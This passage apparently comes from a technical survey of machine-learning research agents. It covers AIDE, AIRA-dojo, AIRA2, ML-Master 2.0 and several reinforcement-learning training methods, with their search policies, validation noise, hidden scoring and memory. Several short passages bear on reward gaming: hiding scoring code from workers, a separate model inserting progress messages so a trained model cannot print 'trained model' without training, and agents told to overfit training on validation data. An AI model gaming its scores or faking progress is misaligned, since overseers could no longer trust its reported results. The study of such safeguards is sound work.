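In the algorithm Jiang and colleagues give for AIDE, the harness keeps a tree in which each node is a program with its validation score, and each branch links a program to a revision of it. In each round, the backbone model receives a base program and a summary of earlier attempts and writes a new program. The harness runs and scores the new program, then adds it to the tree.

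The agent follows a fixed rule to choose where to work next. It writes new first drafts until the tree holds a set number of them. After that, if a program has crashed and still has debugging attempts left, the agent tries to repair it. Otherwise it tries to improve a program, usually the best working one. The backbone model writes all the code but doesn't choose which program to work on.

The summary lists scores, settings and error hints from earlier attempts, so the prompt stays short however long the run lasts. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with agents that keep their whole history in the prompt until the history fills the model's context window.

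In an early test on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51 percent of human entrants on average. H2O, a conventional automated machine-learning tool, beat 35 percent, but it had only ten minutes per competition to search for a model.

### Separating the search policy from the operators

AIDE's success could come from its rule for choosing programs or from its instructions for changing them. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, built a framework called AIRA-dojo to test the two separately. They call the choosing rule the *search policy* and each kind of change an *operator*. AIDE's operators are draft, debug and improve, plus a memory operator that supplies the summary. Its search policy is greedy, so among working programs it always returns to

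*v*\* = argmax *F*(*v*),

the program *v* with the highest score *F*. Here *F* is the average from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled data into five parts and tests the program on each part after training it on the other four.

A greedy policy can spend hours on a program that has little room for improvement. Suppose one program scores 0.80 and cannot get any better, while another scores 0.78 but would reach 0.85 after two more changes. The greedy policy keeps modifying the first program because its score is higher, and never returns to the second.

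*Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from game-playing programs, deals with this by giving some credit to programs it has rarely tried. In AIRA-dojo, each program *v* with parent *u* receives the value

*U*(*v*) = *Q*(*v*) + *c* √( ln *N*(*u*) / (*N*(*v*) + ε) ).

*Q*(*v*) is the average score of *v* and the programs descended from it, and *N* is the number of visits. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and *c* sets how strongly the policy favours less-visited branches. This is an *upper-confidence-bound* rule because it ranks each branch by how good it could plausibly be.

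Suppose the tree has two first drafts. Draft A has an average score of 0.80 after eight visits, and draft B has 0.75 after two. With *c* = 0.25, the value that Toledo and colleagues normally used, *U* is 0.80 + 0.13 = 0.93 for A and 0.75 + 0.27 = 1.02 for B. The policy therefore explores B, although A has the better average. With *c* = 0, it would choose A.

The policy then applies the same formula to the chosen draft's revisions and continues down the tree until it reaches a program with no revisions. The backbone model writes five revisions of that program, and the harness runs them. For each new score *F*, every program on the path back to the root has its visit count *N* raised by one, and its average *Q* then changes by (*F* − *Q*)/*N*. For example, if a revision of B scores 0.90, B's average rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Game-playing systems often have to simulate the rest of a game to judge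 a position, but here running a program gives its score directly.

Toledo and colleagues also tried an evolutionary policy. It keeps a fixed-size population of programs, picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, and has the model improve one parent or combine two. The new programs replace the lowest-scoring ones.

### Which part of the search matters

With AIDE's own operators, neither tree search nor evolution did better than the greedy policy, and changing *c* made little difference. Switching off AIDE's memory operator barely changed the medal rate either.

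Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. They told the model to make simple changes to a program at first and more ambitious ones after several revisions. When improving a program, the model received only earlier revisions of that program, which encouraged it to try something different. When debugging, it received all the earlier repair attempts, so that it would not undo one fix with the next. They also encouraged the model to reason longer before answering.

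These operators helped more than tree search did. With DeepSeek R1 as the backbone model and 20 runs on each of the 22 Lite competitions, they raised the greedy policy's medal rate from 39.8 to 45.5 percent. Replacing the greedy policy with tree search then raised the rate to 47.7 percent. With OpenAI's o3, the medal rate was about the same with either policy.

The setup in which an agent runs can also affect its results. AIDE, using o1-preview, had a medal rate of 45.9 percent in AIRA-dojo, compared with the 35.2 percent Chan and colleagues had reported for the same agent and model. AIRA-dojo is more reliable for long runs, but it also gave AIDE a much more powerful graphics processor, so the improvement has at least two possible causes.

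The 2-point advantage of tree search is small for this benchmark. Toledo and colleagues show that the ranking of their agents could easily have been different with only a few runs per task. They recommend at least ten runs per task, and preferably 20, rather than the three requested for MLE-bench.

### Parallel workers and rank-based selection in AIRA2

On tasks that need heavy computation, an agent that runs one program at a time may test only 1 to 20 programs a day. AIRA2, which Meta released in March 2026, has eight workers, each with its own graphics processor. When a worker finishes, the harness gives it another program to revise, without waiting for the other seven.

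AIRA2 also changes the operators. In AIDE, the model answers once and the harness runs whatever it wrote. An AIRA2 worker can take many steps before it submits a program, such as inspecting the data, running a small experiment, reading an error message and fixing the code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues let the worker decide which of these steps the task needs.

The search policy is evolutionary, but it uses ranks instead of raw scores. With *N* programs in the population and *r* as a program's rank (1 is the best), the chance of choosing program *i* as a parent is

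*p*(*i*) = (*N* − *r*ᵢ + 1)^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ (*N* − *r*ⱼ + 1)^(1/*T*).

The *temperature* *T* controls how strongly the policy favours the highest-ranked programs. With four programs and *T* = 1, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. With *T* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 30.

| Rank | Chance at *T* = 1 | Chance at *T* = 0.5 | Chance at *T* = 0.2 |
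|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

AIRA2 runs at *T* = 0.2, which looks almost greedy with four programs but becomes less so as the population grows. Among 100 programs, the top-ranked one has about a 6 percent chance of being selected, and the top ten together have about 47 percent. Because the formula uses ranks, the developers also don't have to adjust it for each competition, where a gap of 0.01 may be huge on one metric and trivial on another.

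In 15 percent of cases the worker receives two parents and combines them. Otherwise it revises one.

Continuing from a program that did worse than its parent can help, as AIRA2's search in a competition on magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms shows. AIRA2 had trained a separate neural network for each type of interaction. It then made the networks predict a second chemical property, which worsened the score. A greedy policy would have gone back to the earlier program. AIRA2's next worker found that training had used only 15 minutes of the available nine hours and that the model was still improving when training stopped. It trained a larger model for longer, which was enough for a bronze medal. The next step used a data preparation method from a much weaker program, and the search later reached gold.

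Such discoveries do not happen in every run. With Gemini 3.0 as the backbone model, AIRA2's average percentile rank on this competition was 78 after 72 hours, with an interval from 61 to 99.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between workers and time. They fitted a curve in which performance depends on the product log(γ*t* + 1) × log(β*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of workers and *t* the hours each one runs. If the total *C* = *n* × *t* is fixed, this product is largest when γ*t* = β*n*, which gives

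*n*\* = √(γ*C*/β).

For Gemini 3.0, the fitted values are γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, so a budget of 24 processor-hours is best divided among about four workers for six hours each. Gemini 3.1 makes most of its progress in the first few hours, so its γ is only 0.481, and the same budget is best divided between two workers for 12 hours each. The fit covers one to eight workers, so predictions for much larger teams would be guesses.

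### Why the best score is usually too good

Every policy described so far relies on the validation score, which is partly luck. If an agent writes equally good programs whose scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*, the highest of 10 scores will be about 1.5*s* too high on average, and the highest of 100 about 2.5*s* too high.

Suppose an agent tests a series of classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, each on a separate set of 1,000 validation rows. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 10 such classifiers will appear to be about 82 percent accurate, and the best of 100 about 83 percent. An agent watching its top score would see steady progress even though the classifiers were no better than the first.

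If the programs are equally good, this does no harm beyond false confidence, because any of them would do. It does more harm when a better program loses to a luckier one. Suppose one classifier has a true accuracy of 81 percent and all the others have 80 percent. The best classifier gets the top score about 28 percent of the time if there are nine others, but only about 6 percent of the time if there are 99. More attempts give an agent more chances to write a good program, but they also make it harder to recognise that program by its score.

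The example exaggerates the problem if all the programs are tested on the same rows, because they then share much of the noise in their scores. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80 percent of 1,000 rows, and exactly one of them is right on 100 of those rows. The noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. It would be 1.8 points if each were tested on a separate random set of 1,000 rows.

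Real validation scores are far from perfect guides to test scores. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of programs that two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, had written for MLE-bench tasks. The program with the better validation score also had the better test score in 72.2 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent.

They also asked language models to predict the winner from the code and a written report on the data, without running the code. The best model was right 61.5 percent of the time. Because a single run can take up to nine hours, even a prediction this weak is useful for discarding poor ideas early. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that runs only the programs it expects to do well, and it converged six times faster than the agent they compared it with.

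### How much the wrong choice costs

Toledo and colleagues measured how much worse agents perform because they rely on validation scores. They let some agents use the hidden test score, which a real agent never sees. In one version, the agent searched using validation scores and used the test score only to choose its final solution. In another, it used the test score for both the search and the final choice.

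The agents often wrote a medal-winning program but submitted a different one. Changing only which program they submitted would raise the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search policy, according to the paper's summary (the detailed results give 9 to 11.6). This is a larger gain than the new operators or tree search produced.

Using the test score throughout raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolution, 15 for the greedy policy with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE. For tree search and evolution, the choice of which program to submit accounted for the whole difference. For the two greedy agents it accounted for more than 60 percent, and the rest came from searching in the wrong direction. This makes sense because a greedy policy keeps returning to the program with the luckiest score, while the other policies spread their attempts more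 widely.

These gains are upper limits on what better selection could achieve. Test scores are also noisy, and some MLE-bench test sets are very small, such as the 29 images in the document-cleaning competition. When an experimenter picks the highest test score from a large tree, some of the apparent gain is luck, which no selection method could reproduce without seeing the test scores.

A simpler check suggests that much of the loss is still real. If the agent could submit the three programs with the best validation scores and count only the best result, it would gain about 10 points. The good program was usually near the top of the agent's list but not first.

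### Scoring programs outside the agent's control

In AIDE and in most of the AIRA-dojo experiments, each program calculates and prints its own validation score, so a bug can distort the score more seriously than chance does. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they tied. An agent's program stored the correct outcomes as words, but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, whatever the program predicted. A greedy policy would have ranked this program best for the rest of the run.

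AIRA2 avoids this by taking scoring away from the workers. Before the search begins, the harness randomly splits the data 80/10/10, as described earlier, and uses the same split for every program and every run. When a worker submits a program, the harness runs it in a separate container, scores its predictions on the first hidden tenth and returns only the score. It saves the second hidden tenth for the final choice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call this *hidden consistent evaluation*.

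AIRA2 is at a disadvantage under this arrangement because it does not retrain the winning program on the hidden data, and so competes with only 80 percent of the labels that other agents may use.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the mean percentile rank over 30 competitions, mostly with three runs each. All versions below use Gemini 3.0.

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
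|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Operators that answer only once | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Eight workers that always start from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Programs report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 5 points, so small differences mean little. Four workers did as well as eight. The advantage of multi-step operators over simple ones shrank from 5.5 points at 3 hours to 2.3 at 72. Simple operators nearly catch up given enough time because the search passes error messages and results from one attempt to the next.

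Building on earlier programs and hidden evaluation both had large effects that grew with time. Workers that always started from scratch improved quickly but then levelled off, and after 72 hours eight of them had done little better than a single worker that built on earlier programs. Hidden evaluation added 15 points at 24 hours and almost 20 at 72. (The gains given in the paper's text are slightly lower, at 13.0 and 18.4.) Without it, two extra days of computing brought no improvement.

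With Gemini 3.1, the complete AIRA2 did better still, with an average percentile rank of 81.5 after one day and 83.1 after three days. The best competing system, CobraAgent, reached 72.7 in one day, but it used one processor while AIRA2 used eight. AIRA2's percentile rank was about the same, 71.7, after three hours, when it had used as many processor-hours as CobraAgent used in a day.

The ranking also depends on the measure. After 24 hours, CobraAgent had won medals in 78.9 percent of its attempts and AIRA2 in 72.2 percent, but AIRA2 had won gold in 41.1 percent and CobraAgent in 16.7 percent.

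With one worker and Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 reached a percentile rank of 56.8 after 24 hours. MLEvolve and MARS, which also used Gemini 3.0 and one processor, reached 64.1 and 60.4. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that their design may be a poor choice for small budgets. AIRA2's record results show what it can do with a strong model and a lot of computing, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with other methods on equal terms. The section "Results on work closer to open-ended research" covers AIRA2's attempts at tasks drawn from recent research papers.

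### Overfitting or noisy measurement

Toledo and colleagues described the growing gap between validation and test results as overfitting. When they extended their runs to 90 hours, validation scores kept rising throughout, but AIDE's medal rate levelled off and tree search's began to decline after about 50 hours. The greedy policy with the new operators climbed to a medal rate of about 53 percent before it declined too.

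Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, later argued that the cause was unreliable scores, not agents fitting their programs to particular validation rows. Programs split the data in different ways and sometimes contained bugs, so a lucky split or a false perfect score could send the search in the wrong direction.

These explanations have different remedies. If agents gradually fit their programs to the validation rows, even a perfectly consistent score will become a worse guide to performance on new data the more they use it, and a long search will need fresh data. If the measurement is inconsistent, a fixed scoring procedure should be enough.

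Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether AIRA2's search had overfitted to the tenth of the data that guided it. They chose the final program in two ways, using either that tenth or another tenth that the search had never touched. The two methods performed almost equally well, and test results continued to improve under both. Overfitting should have made the first method's test results worse than the second's, and increasingly so over time. The best program by test score was only about 4 percentile points better than the one AIRA2 chose.

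This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit much to its search data in 72 hours, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in the earlier experiments. Hidden consistent evaluation fixes the split, hides the labels, moves the scoring code out of the agent's reach and reserves separate data for the final choice, and the experiment removed all four changes at once. The comparison of the two tenths shows that the separate data for the final choice added little, but nobody has tested the other three changes individually. Most of the benefit might come from catching bugs or from fixing the split.

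By contrast, the experiments by Toledo and colleagues show how much an agent loses when it relies on self-reported scores, but they cannot identify the cause, because a bug, a lucky split and true overfitting can all produce a high validation score and a disappointing test score.

The disagreement is partly about what "overfitting" means. In a 2010 paper on choosing between models, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot argued that optimising a noisy validation score is itself a way of overfitting. In that broad sense, Toledo and colleagues were right to use the term. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean something close to memorising the validation data, and their experiment is evidence against overfitting of that kind.

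Independent evidence supports them, at least for large validation sets. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. As in AIRA2, the agents could not see the validation examples and received only a score. Some made several hundred attempts. Their validation results stayed close to their results on separate data they never used.

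In a second experiment, the agents did not even receive a score. They learned only whether each new program had beaten the previous best, and they still did as well or slightly better. Feedback this sparse limits how far an agent can overfit. If the feedback can take only *M* different forms over a whole run, then with probability 1 − δ the validation error is within

√( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

of the true error, where *n* is the number of validation examples and errors lie between 0 and 1. The number of possible forms enters only through its logarithm, so repeated use of a large validation set costs surprisingly little. After 50 attempts and seven improvements, *M* is about 14 million. With 5,000 validation examples, and with the allowed 5 percent chance of error shared among the seven improvements, the guarantee is still within 4.7 percentage points.

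Bertran and colleagues also got their agents to overfit by giving them direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Hiding the labels therefore removes the easiest way for an agent to overfit.

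Human competitors on Kaggle are in a similar position, because the public leaderboard scores every entry on the same hidden rows, which entrants don't control. Bertran and colleagues cite an analysis by Rebecca Roelofs and others that compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little serious overfitting.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found another sign that consistency matters. When an agent made a series of independent attempts, its selection gap was 6.8 percentile points. When it worked in one long session, the gap was 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the agent in the long session kept using the same validation code, so its scores were easier to compare. (Whether strong models need a hand-built search at all is a matter for the section "Which approach does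 better when conditions are equal".)

These reassuring results may not carry over to small datasets. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. With 100 examples, the margin in the guarantee above would widen from 4.7 to 33 percentage points, too loose to be useful. The document-cleaning competition has 115 training images, so AIRA2's split would put only 11 or 12 in each hidden set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also expect that overfitting in the narrow sense could become a problem once agents have much more computing power.

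A fixed hidden split also doesn't help when the validation data differ systematically from the test data. In the energy forecast described earlier, the agent's program did well in validation because it used readings that arrived too late in the real test. A random split of the historical data would have contained the same readings, so every program that relied on them would have received a consistent but misleading score.

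## Agents that carry experience from one task to the next

AIDE starts every competition with an empty record, so it can repeat a mistake that wasted six hours in the previous one. To avoid this, the agent can write down what it learned and read its notes on later tasks, or its developers can use the results of past experiments to train the backbone model.

### Written lessons in Agent K and ML-Master 2.0

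*Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) describes Agent K, whose design follows David Kolb's theory that people learn by doing something, reflecting on what happened, drawing a general lesson and trying it out. The design separates running code and reading its output from reflecting on the results and drawing general lessons. The agent starts in a closely structured setting and later works with more freedom.

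According to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026), Agent K earned an Elo-MMR rating of 1694 over 81 tasks, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B. Elo-MMR is similar to a chess rating but is calculated from finishing positions in contests with many entrants. Agent K's rating was above the median for the Kaggle Masters in the study, who hold the site's second-highest rank. The rating doesn't show how much Agent K's memory helped, because the backbone model and the rest of the harness also affect the agent's results.

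ML-Master 2.0 offers better evidence because its developers tested the memory separately. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes three memory stores, called experience, knowledge and wisdom. Experience is the raw record of current work, such as code and error messages. Once the agent has a working program, it plans several directions for improvement and tries them in parallel. After each round, a language model summarizes the results for the knowledge store, and the harness drops the raw logs. In a competition on apple leaf diseases, one summary recorded that a larger image network and more detailed pictures had been decisive.

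Only the third store, wisdom, outlasts the task. When a task ends, the language model writes up how the best program prepared its data and trained its model. On a new task, the agent condenses the task description into a paragraph of under 250 tokens (word fragments) and retrieves the lessons from every earlier task whose description is similar enough by the cosine measure DS-Agent also uses. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* singles out ML-Master 2.0 for building its store from tasks the agent itself has completed. AutoMind, by contrast, uses a fixed collection of 3,237 forum posts about 455 competitions, together with recent papers.

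The lessons are concrete, despite the name "wisdom". The model writes them under instructions to leave out no parameters and to include enough detail for an engineer to more or less reproduce the code. The prompt for the first draft on a new task requires the program to use the retrieved lessons, so the agent starts with a detailed recipe for a similar problem.

### What the memory adds

Zhu and colleagues filled the store using 407 Kaggle competitions, none of which are in MLE-bench. ML-Master 2.0, running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, won medals in 56.4 percent of all 75 MLE-bench competitions in the standard 24 hours. To see what each store contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran each version once on the 22 Lite competitions.

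| Version of ML-Master 2.0 | Above the median human score | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| No lessons from earlier tasks | 72.7% | 54.5% |
| No summaries of earlier rounds | 81.8% | 59.1% |
| No record of its own runs, so no revision | 36.4% | 22.7% |

The agent won 16 medals with lessons from earlier tasks and 12 without them. Each version was run only once, so the evidence is thin. But the complete agent was fairly steady over three other runs, averaging 75.8 percent with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the difference is probably not all luck.

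The version in the last row still had its recipes from past competitions but could not revise its program after seeing the results, and it won only five medals. The recipes gave the agent a better start but did not replace experiments on the task itself.

The memory may also have had help from near-duplicates, because excluding the MLE-bench competitions does not exclude other years' editions of the same contests.

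### Changing the weights instead

Notes take up space in the prompt, and the backbone model has to apply them correctly every time. Training builds the experience into the model's weights. Du and colleagues state the aim as making

*J*(π) = E[*S*(*ŷ*)]

as large as possible. Here π is the *policy*, the model's probabilities for its next action given everything it has seen so far, *ŷ* is the program it submits when its time runs out, and *S* is the test score. The average E is over all the ways a run could go.

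Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The model acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure changes the weights in the direction

∇ log π(*a* | *s*) · *Â*,

which makes action *a* more likely in situation *s* when the *advantage* *Â* is positive and less likely when it is negative. The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than usual.

This works well for ordinary programming because tests run in seconds, but machine-learning code is much slower. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, measured an average of 196 seconds per execution on 60 MLE-bench tasks, and training needs thousands of executions. Rewards are also sparse, because a weak model's programs often crash before they produce a score. Even when a run succeeds, the score doesn't show which of several dozen decisions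 helped.

### Why fast programs crowd out good ones

Slow experiments can also bias training toward programs that run quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) found this problem when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. To save time, their system runs many programs at once and updates the model as soon as enough of them finish. On a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, the model soon settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, and it stopped writing slower programs that scored better.

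If the policy chooses program *x* with probability π(*x*) and the program takes time Δ*t*, then a training period of length *T* yields about

*n* = π(*x*) · *T* / Δ*t*

results from it. Suppose the model writes two programs equally often. One takes a minute and has an advantage of 0.2, and the other takes ten minutes and has an advantage of 1.0. In an hour, a machine that runs only the fast program returns 60 results, and a machine that runs only the slow one returns six. The total push towards the fast program is 60 × 0.2 = 12, and the push towards the slow one is 6 × 1.0 = 6. Training favours the worse program two to one, purely because it reports back more often.

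Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. In the example, the pushes become 60 × 1 × 0.2 = 12 and 6 × 10 × 1.0 = 60, which restores the five-to-one ratio of the advantages. In practice, they divide the times by the batch average so that one long run doesn't cause an enormous update. With this correction, the model wrote slower and better programs for the pizza task, including one that took 115 seconds and scored 0.66. Average running time still fell during training. One likely reason is that a program that times out returns no result, which weighting can't correct.

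They also give credit for partial progress. A second copy of the model, which is not trained, adds print statements to each program that output messages such as "loaded data" when a stage is complete. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each message that appears adds 0.1. A program that crashes just after loading its data therefore scores −9.8, and one that crashes while saving its predictions scores slightly more. A program that produces a valid submission receives its actual score. The copy has to be separate because a model that inserted its own messages could learn to print "trained model" without training anything.

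After training, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE harness by an average of 22 percent over 12 MLE-bench tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, for one to three days on eight GPUs, and tested it on the same task. The reward came from MLE-bench's own grader, so the model learned from the hidden test labels, and the reported result is the best of 128 programs as scored by that grader. AIDE had neither advantage. The experiment shows that a small model can improve a great deal at one task, but no copy carried what it learned over to another task. Yang and colleagues leave training one agent on many tasks to future work.

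### One edit at a time in ML-Agent

Liu and colleagues trained ML-Agent, which runs on Qwen2.5-7B, on nine tasks and tested it on ten new ones from MLE-bench. Each task comes with an evaluation script and a working training script, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for many of the tasks. The agent therefore has to improve an existing program rather than get a first one running.

In the first of two training stages, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini produced 10,000 demonstrations on the nine tasks, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. Without guidance, a model tends to suggest the same few edits, so Liu and colleagues built a pool of at least 100 ideas per task, kept the ten that differed most from the rest, and told the demonstrating agent to begin with one to three of them.

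Reinforcement learning came second. A complete run takes too long to repeat thousands of times, so the system picks a moment from a recorded demonstration, lets the model take a single action and rewards it at once. An error or an invalid action earns −1. Reading a file earns 0, and so does running out of memory. A successful edit earns

*R* = (*m*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ) / (*m*_best − *m*_init),

where *m*ₜ and *m*ₜ₊₁ are the scores before and after the edit, *m*_init is the starter script's score and *m*_best is the best human score. If the starter script is 60 percent accurate and the best human entry 95 percent, an edit that raises accuracy from 70 to 77 percent earns 7/35, or 0.2.

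This largely removes the problem of assigning credit, because each reward belongs to one action. But it also means the model cannot learn to accept a temporary loss for a later gain, a trade-off AIRA2 made in the competition on interactions between atoms.

On the ten new tasks, ML-Agent improved on the starter script by an average of 15.9 percent. The average is misleading because two tasks, recognising individual whales and cleaning up scanned documents, account for almost four fifths of it. The median gain was under 2 percent. A large percentage gain can also mean that the starter script was poor.

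The average gain on new tasks grew with the number of training tasks. It was close to zero after imitation alone, and reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks raised it to about 3, 6 and 16 percent, respectively. More varied training evidently helped with unfamiliar tasks, though the same few tasks probably account for much of these averages.

### Small synthetic tasks in SandMLE

If dataset size is what makes practice slow, smaller datasets should help. SandMLE, a system from Zhou and colleagues at Meta, uses language models to invent new competitions with 50 to 200 examples each. The researchers decided against shrinking real competitions because a new, smaller test set would make the old leaderboard meaningless.

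The process starts from 60 MLE-bench tasks, none of them in the Lite set. One of these seed tasks is to identify animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras. A language model reduces it to its abstract structure, 23 image classes of very unequal size, and applies that structure to a new setting, damage to city roads photographed from a moving vehicle. It also adds motion blur to make the task harder. Another model writes code that draws 147 artificial road images and labels them by a hidden rule based on edges, contrast and texture. The code then trains simple baseline models, whose scores help set the medal thresholds. Of 1,200 candidate tasks, 912 passed the automatic checks, and 848 of those were used for training. Average running time fell from 196 seconds to 14.

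That made it practical to train on complete runs with *group relative policy optimization*. The model attempts the same task several times, four in this case, and the advantage of attempt *i* is

*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The formula compares the attempts with each other, so it needs no separate estimate of how hard the task is.

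The reward is the sum of points for milestones: 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median threshold, 0.2 each for bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. Suppose one of four attempts fails to produce a submission and earns 0.1, two make valid but weak submissions and earn 0.4 each, and one reaches bronze and earns 0.7. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes every action in the bronze run more likely, including any that were useless.

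If only formatting and gold earned rewards, all four attempts would have earned 0.1, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from them. Zhou and colleagues trained their largest model, Qwen3-30B, with a reward of that kind, and its medal rate was 13.6 percent, the same as before training. When the milestones also earned rewards, the rate was 27.3 percent.

On the 22 Lite competitions, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from three medals to five, the 14-billion model from four to five and the 30-billion model from three to six. The paper's summary reports these gains of one to three medals as relative improvements of 20 to 67 percent over models that had only imitated demonstrations. The 30-billion model's share of valid submissions rose from 68 to 100 percent, so part of what it learned was to submit a valid entry every time.

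The effect on the 30-billion-parameter model also depended on the harness. In an AIRA harness, the model's medal rate rose from 18.2 to 27.3 percent, but in AIDE it stayed at 13.6 percent. On 62 other Kaggle tasks from the MLE-Dojo benchmark, its average standing against human entrants rose from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100 in the benchmark's own harness, and from 26.0 to 28.7 in AIDE.

### MLExpert's tasks and demonstrations

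MLExpert, from East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, combines demonstrations with practice on real competitions. It starts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at any time.

Du and colleagues first needed many more tasks. Their task factory filters a list of 11,649 Kaggle competitions for finished ones with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 gigabytes of data. Language-model agents then work out how the data are organised, set aside some labelled examples as a hidden test set, and write a scoring program. Other agents run the tasks, look for faults such as the same example appearing in both training and test data, and send errors back for repair. People reviewed the resulting 160 tasks and rejected six for problems with labels or scoring. Du and colleagues added 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo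 and built scientific tasks from 164 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They removed any training task that overlapped with MLE-bench or with NatureBench, the scientific benchmark they later used for testing.

The model then learned from demonstrations in two stages, first from general coding work and then from 636 recorded runs by two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Of those runs, 412 were on Kaggle tasks and 224 were on the scientific ones.

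A long run may contain a good solution followed by hours of decline, which nobody would want a model to imitate. For the Kaggle runs, Du and colleagues therefore scored each submission by its leaderboard standing *b*, from 0 to 1, and discarded runs that never reached 0.4. For the others, they measured how far the later submissions fell below the best one:

*d* = (*b*_best − average of later *b*) / *b*_best.

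Suppose a run's submissions score 0.50, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70. The best is 0.80 and the later ones average 0.65, so *d* = 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19. This exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the demonstration ends shortly after the second submission. If the last two had scored 0.79 and 0.78, *d* would have been about 0.02 and the filter would have kept the run up to its last submission. The filter keeps crashes and mistakes that come before the best result, so the demonstration also shows the model how to recover from them.

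### A reward for each experiment

In the final stage, MLExpert practises on its own. Du and colleagues divide each run into windows, each containing every decision between one experiment's result and the next. All the decisions in a window share a single reward, so MLExpert gets feedback after each experiment rather than after a run of many hours, and that feedback covers all the analysis and coding that led up to the experiment.

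| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's actions caused an error | −1.0 |
| No error, but no submission to score | −0.6 |
| Valid submission without a medal | −0.4 + *T* |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 + *T* |
| Gold | 2.0 + *T* |

*T* is 0.2 if the score is better than the previous valid submission's, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if it is the same or there was no earlier valid submission.

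Suppose the first program crashes. Every decision that led to it gets a reward of −1.0. The model then fixes the bug and makes a valid submission that earns no medal, which gets −0.4. Next it tries a better network and reaches bronze, which gets 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. If the next change lowers the score but keeps the bronze, the reward is 0.8.

Unlike group relative optimization, this method uses the reward directly as the advantage. A model that climbs from last place to just below bronze earns −0.2, so training makes the decisions behind that climb less likely. A model that slips from a comfortable gold to a narrow one earns 1.8. The reward mostly trains the model to win medals, and *T* adds only a slight preference for progress. That preference still seems to matter, since the medal rate on the Lite competitions fell from 72.7 to 66.7 percent when Du and colleagues left *T* out.

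A long run can span several updates to the model, so a window may contain decisions made by an older version. The system weights each token's contribution to an update by the ratio of its probabilities under the newer and older versions, and excludes tokens whose ratio falls outside the range 0.2 to 4. With this method, the hardware that updates the model spent 39 percent of its time waiting for data, compared with 88 percent when it had to wait for complete runs.

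Du and colleagues do not weight windows by duration. Tasks with quick experiments produce more windows per hour than tasks with slow ones, so the bias that Yang and colleagues described could be present here too.

### How much MLExpert improved

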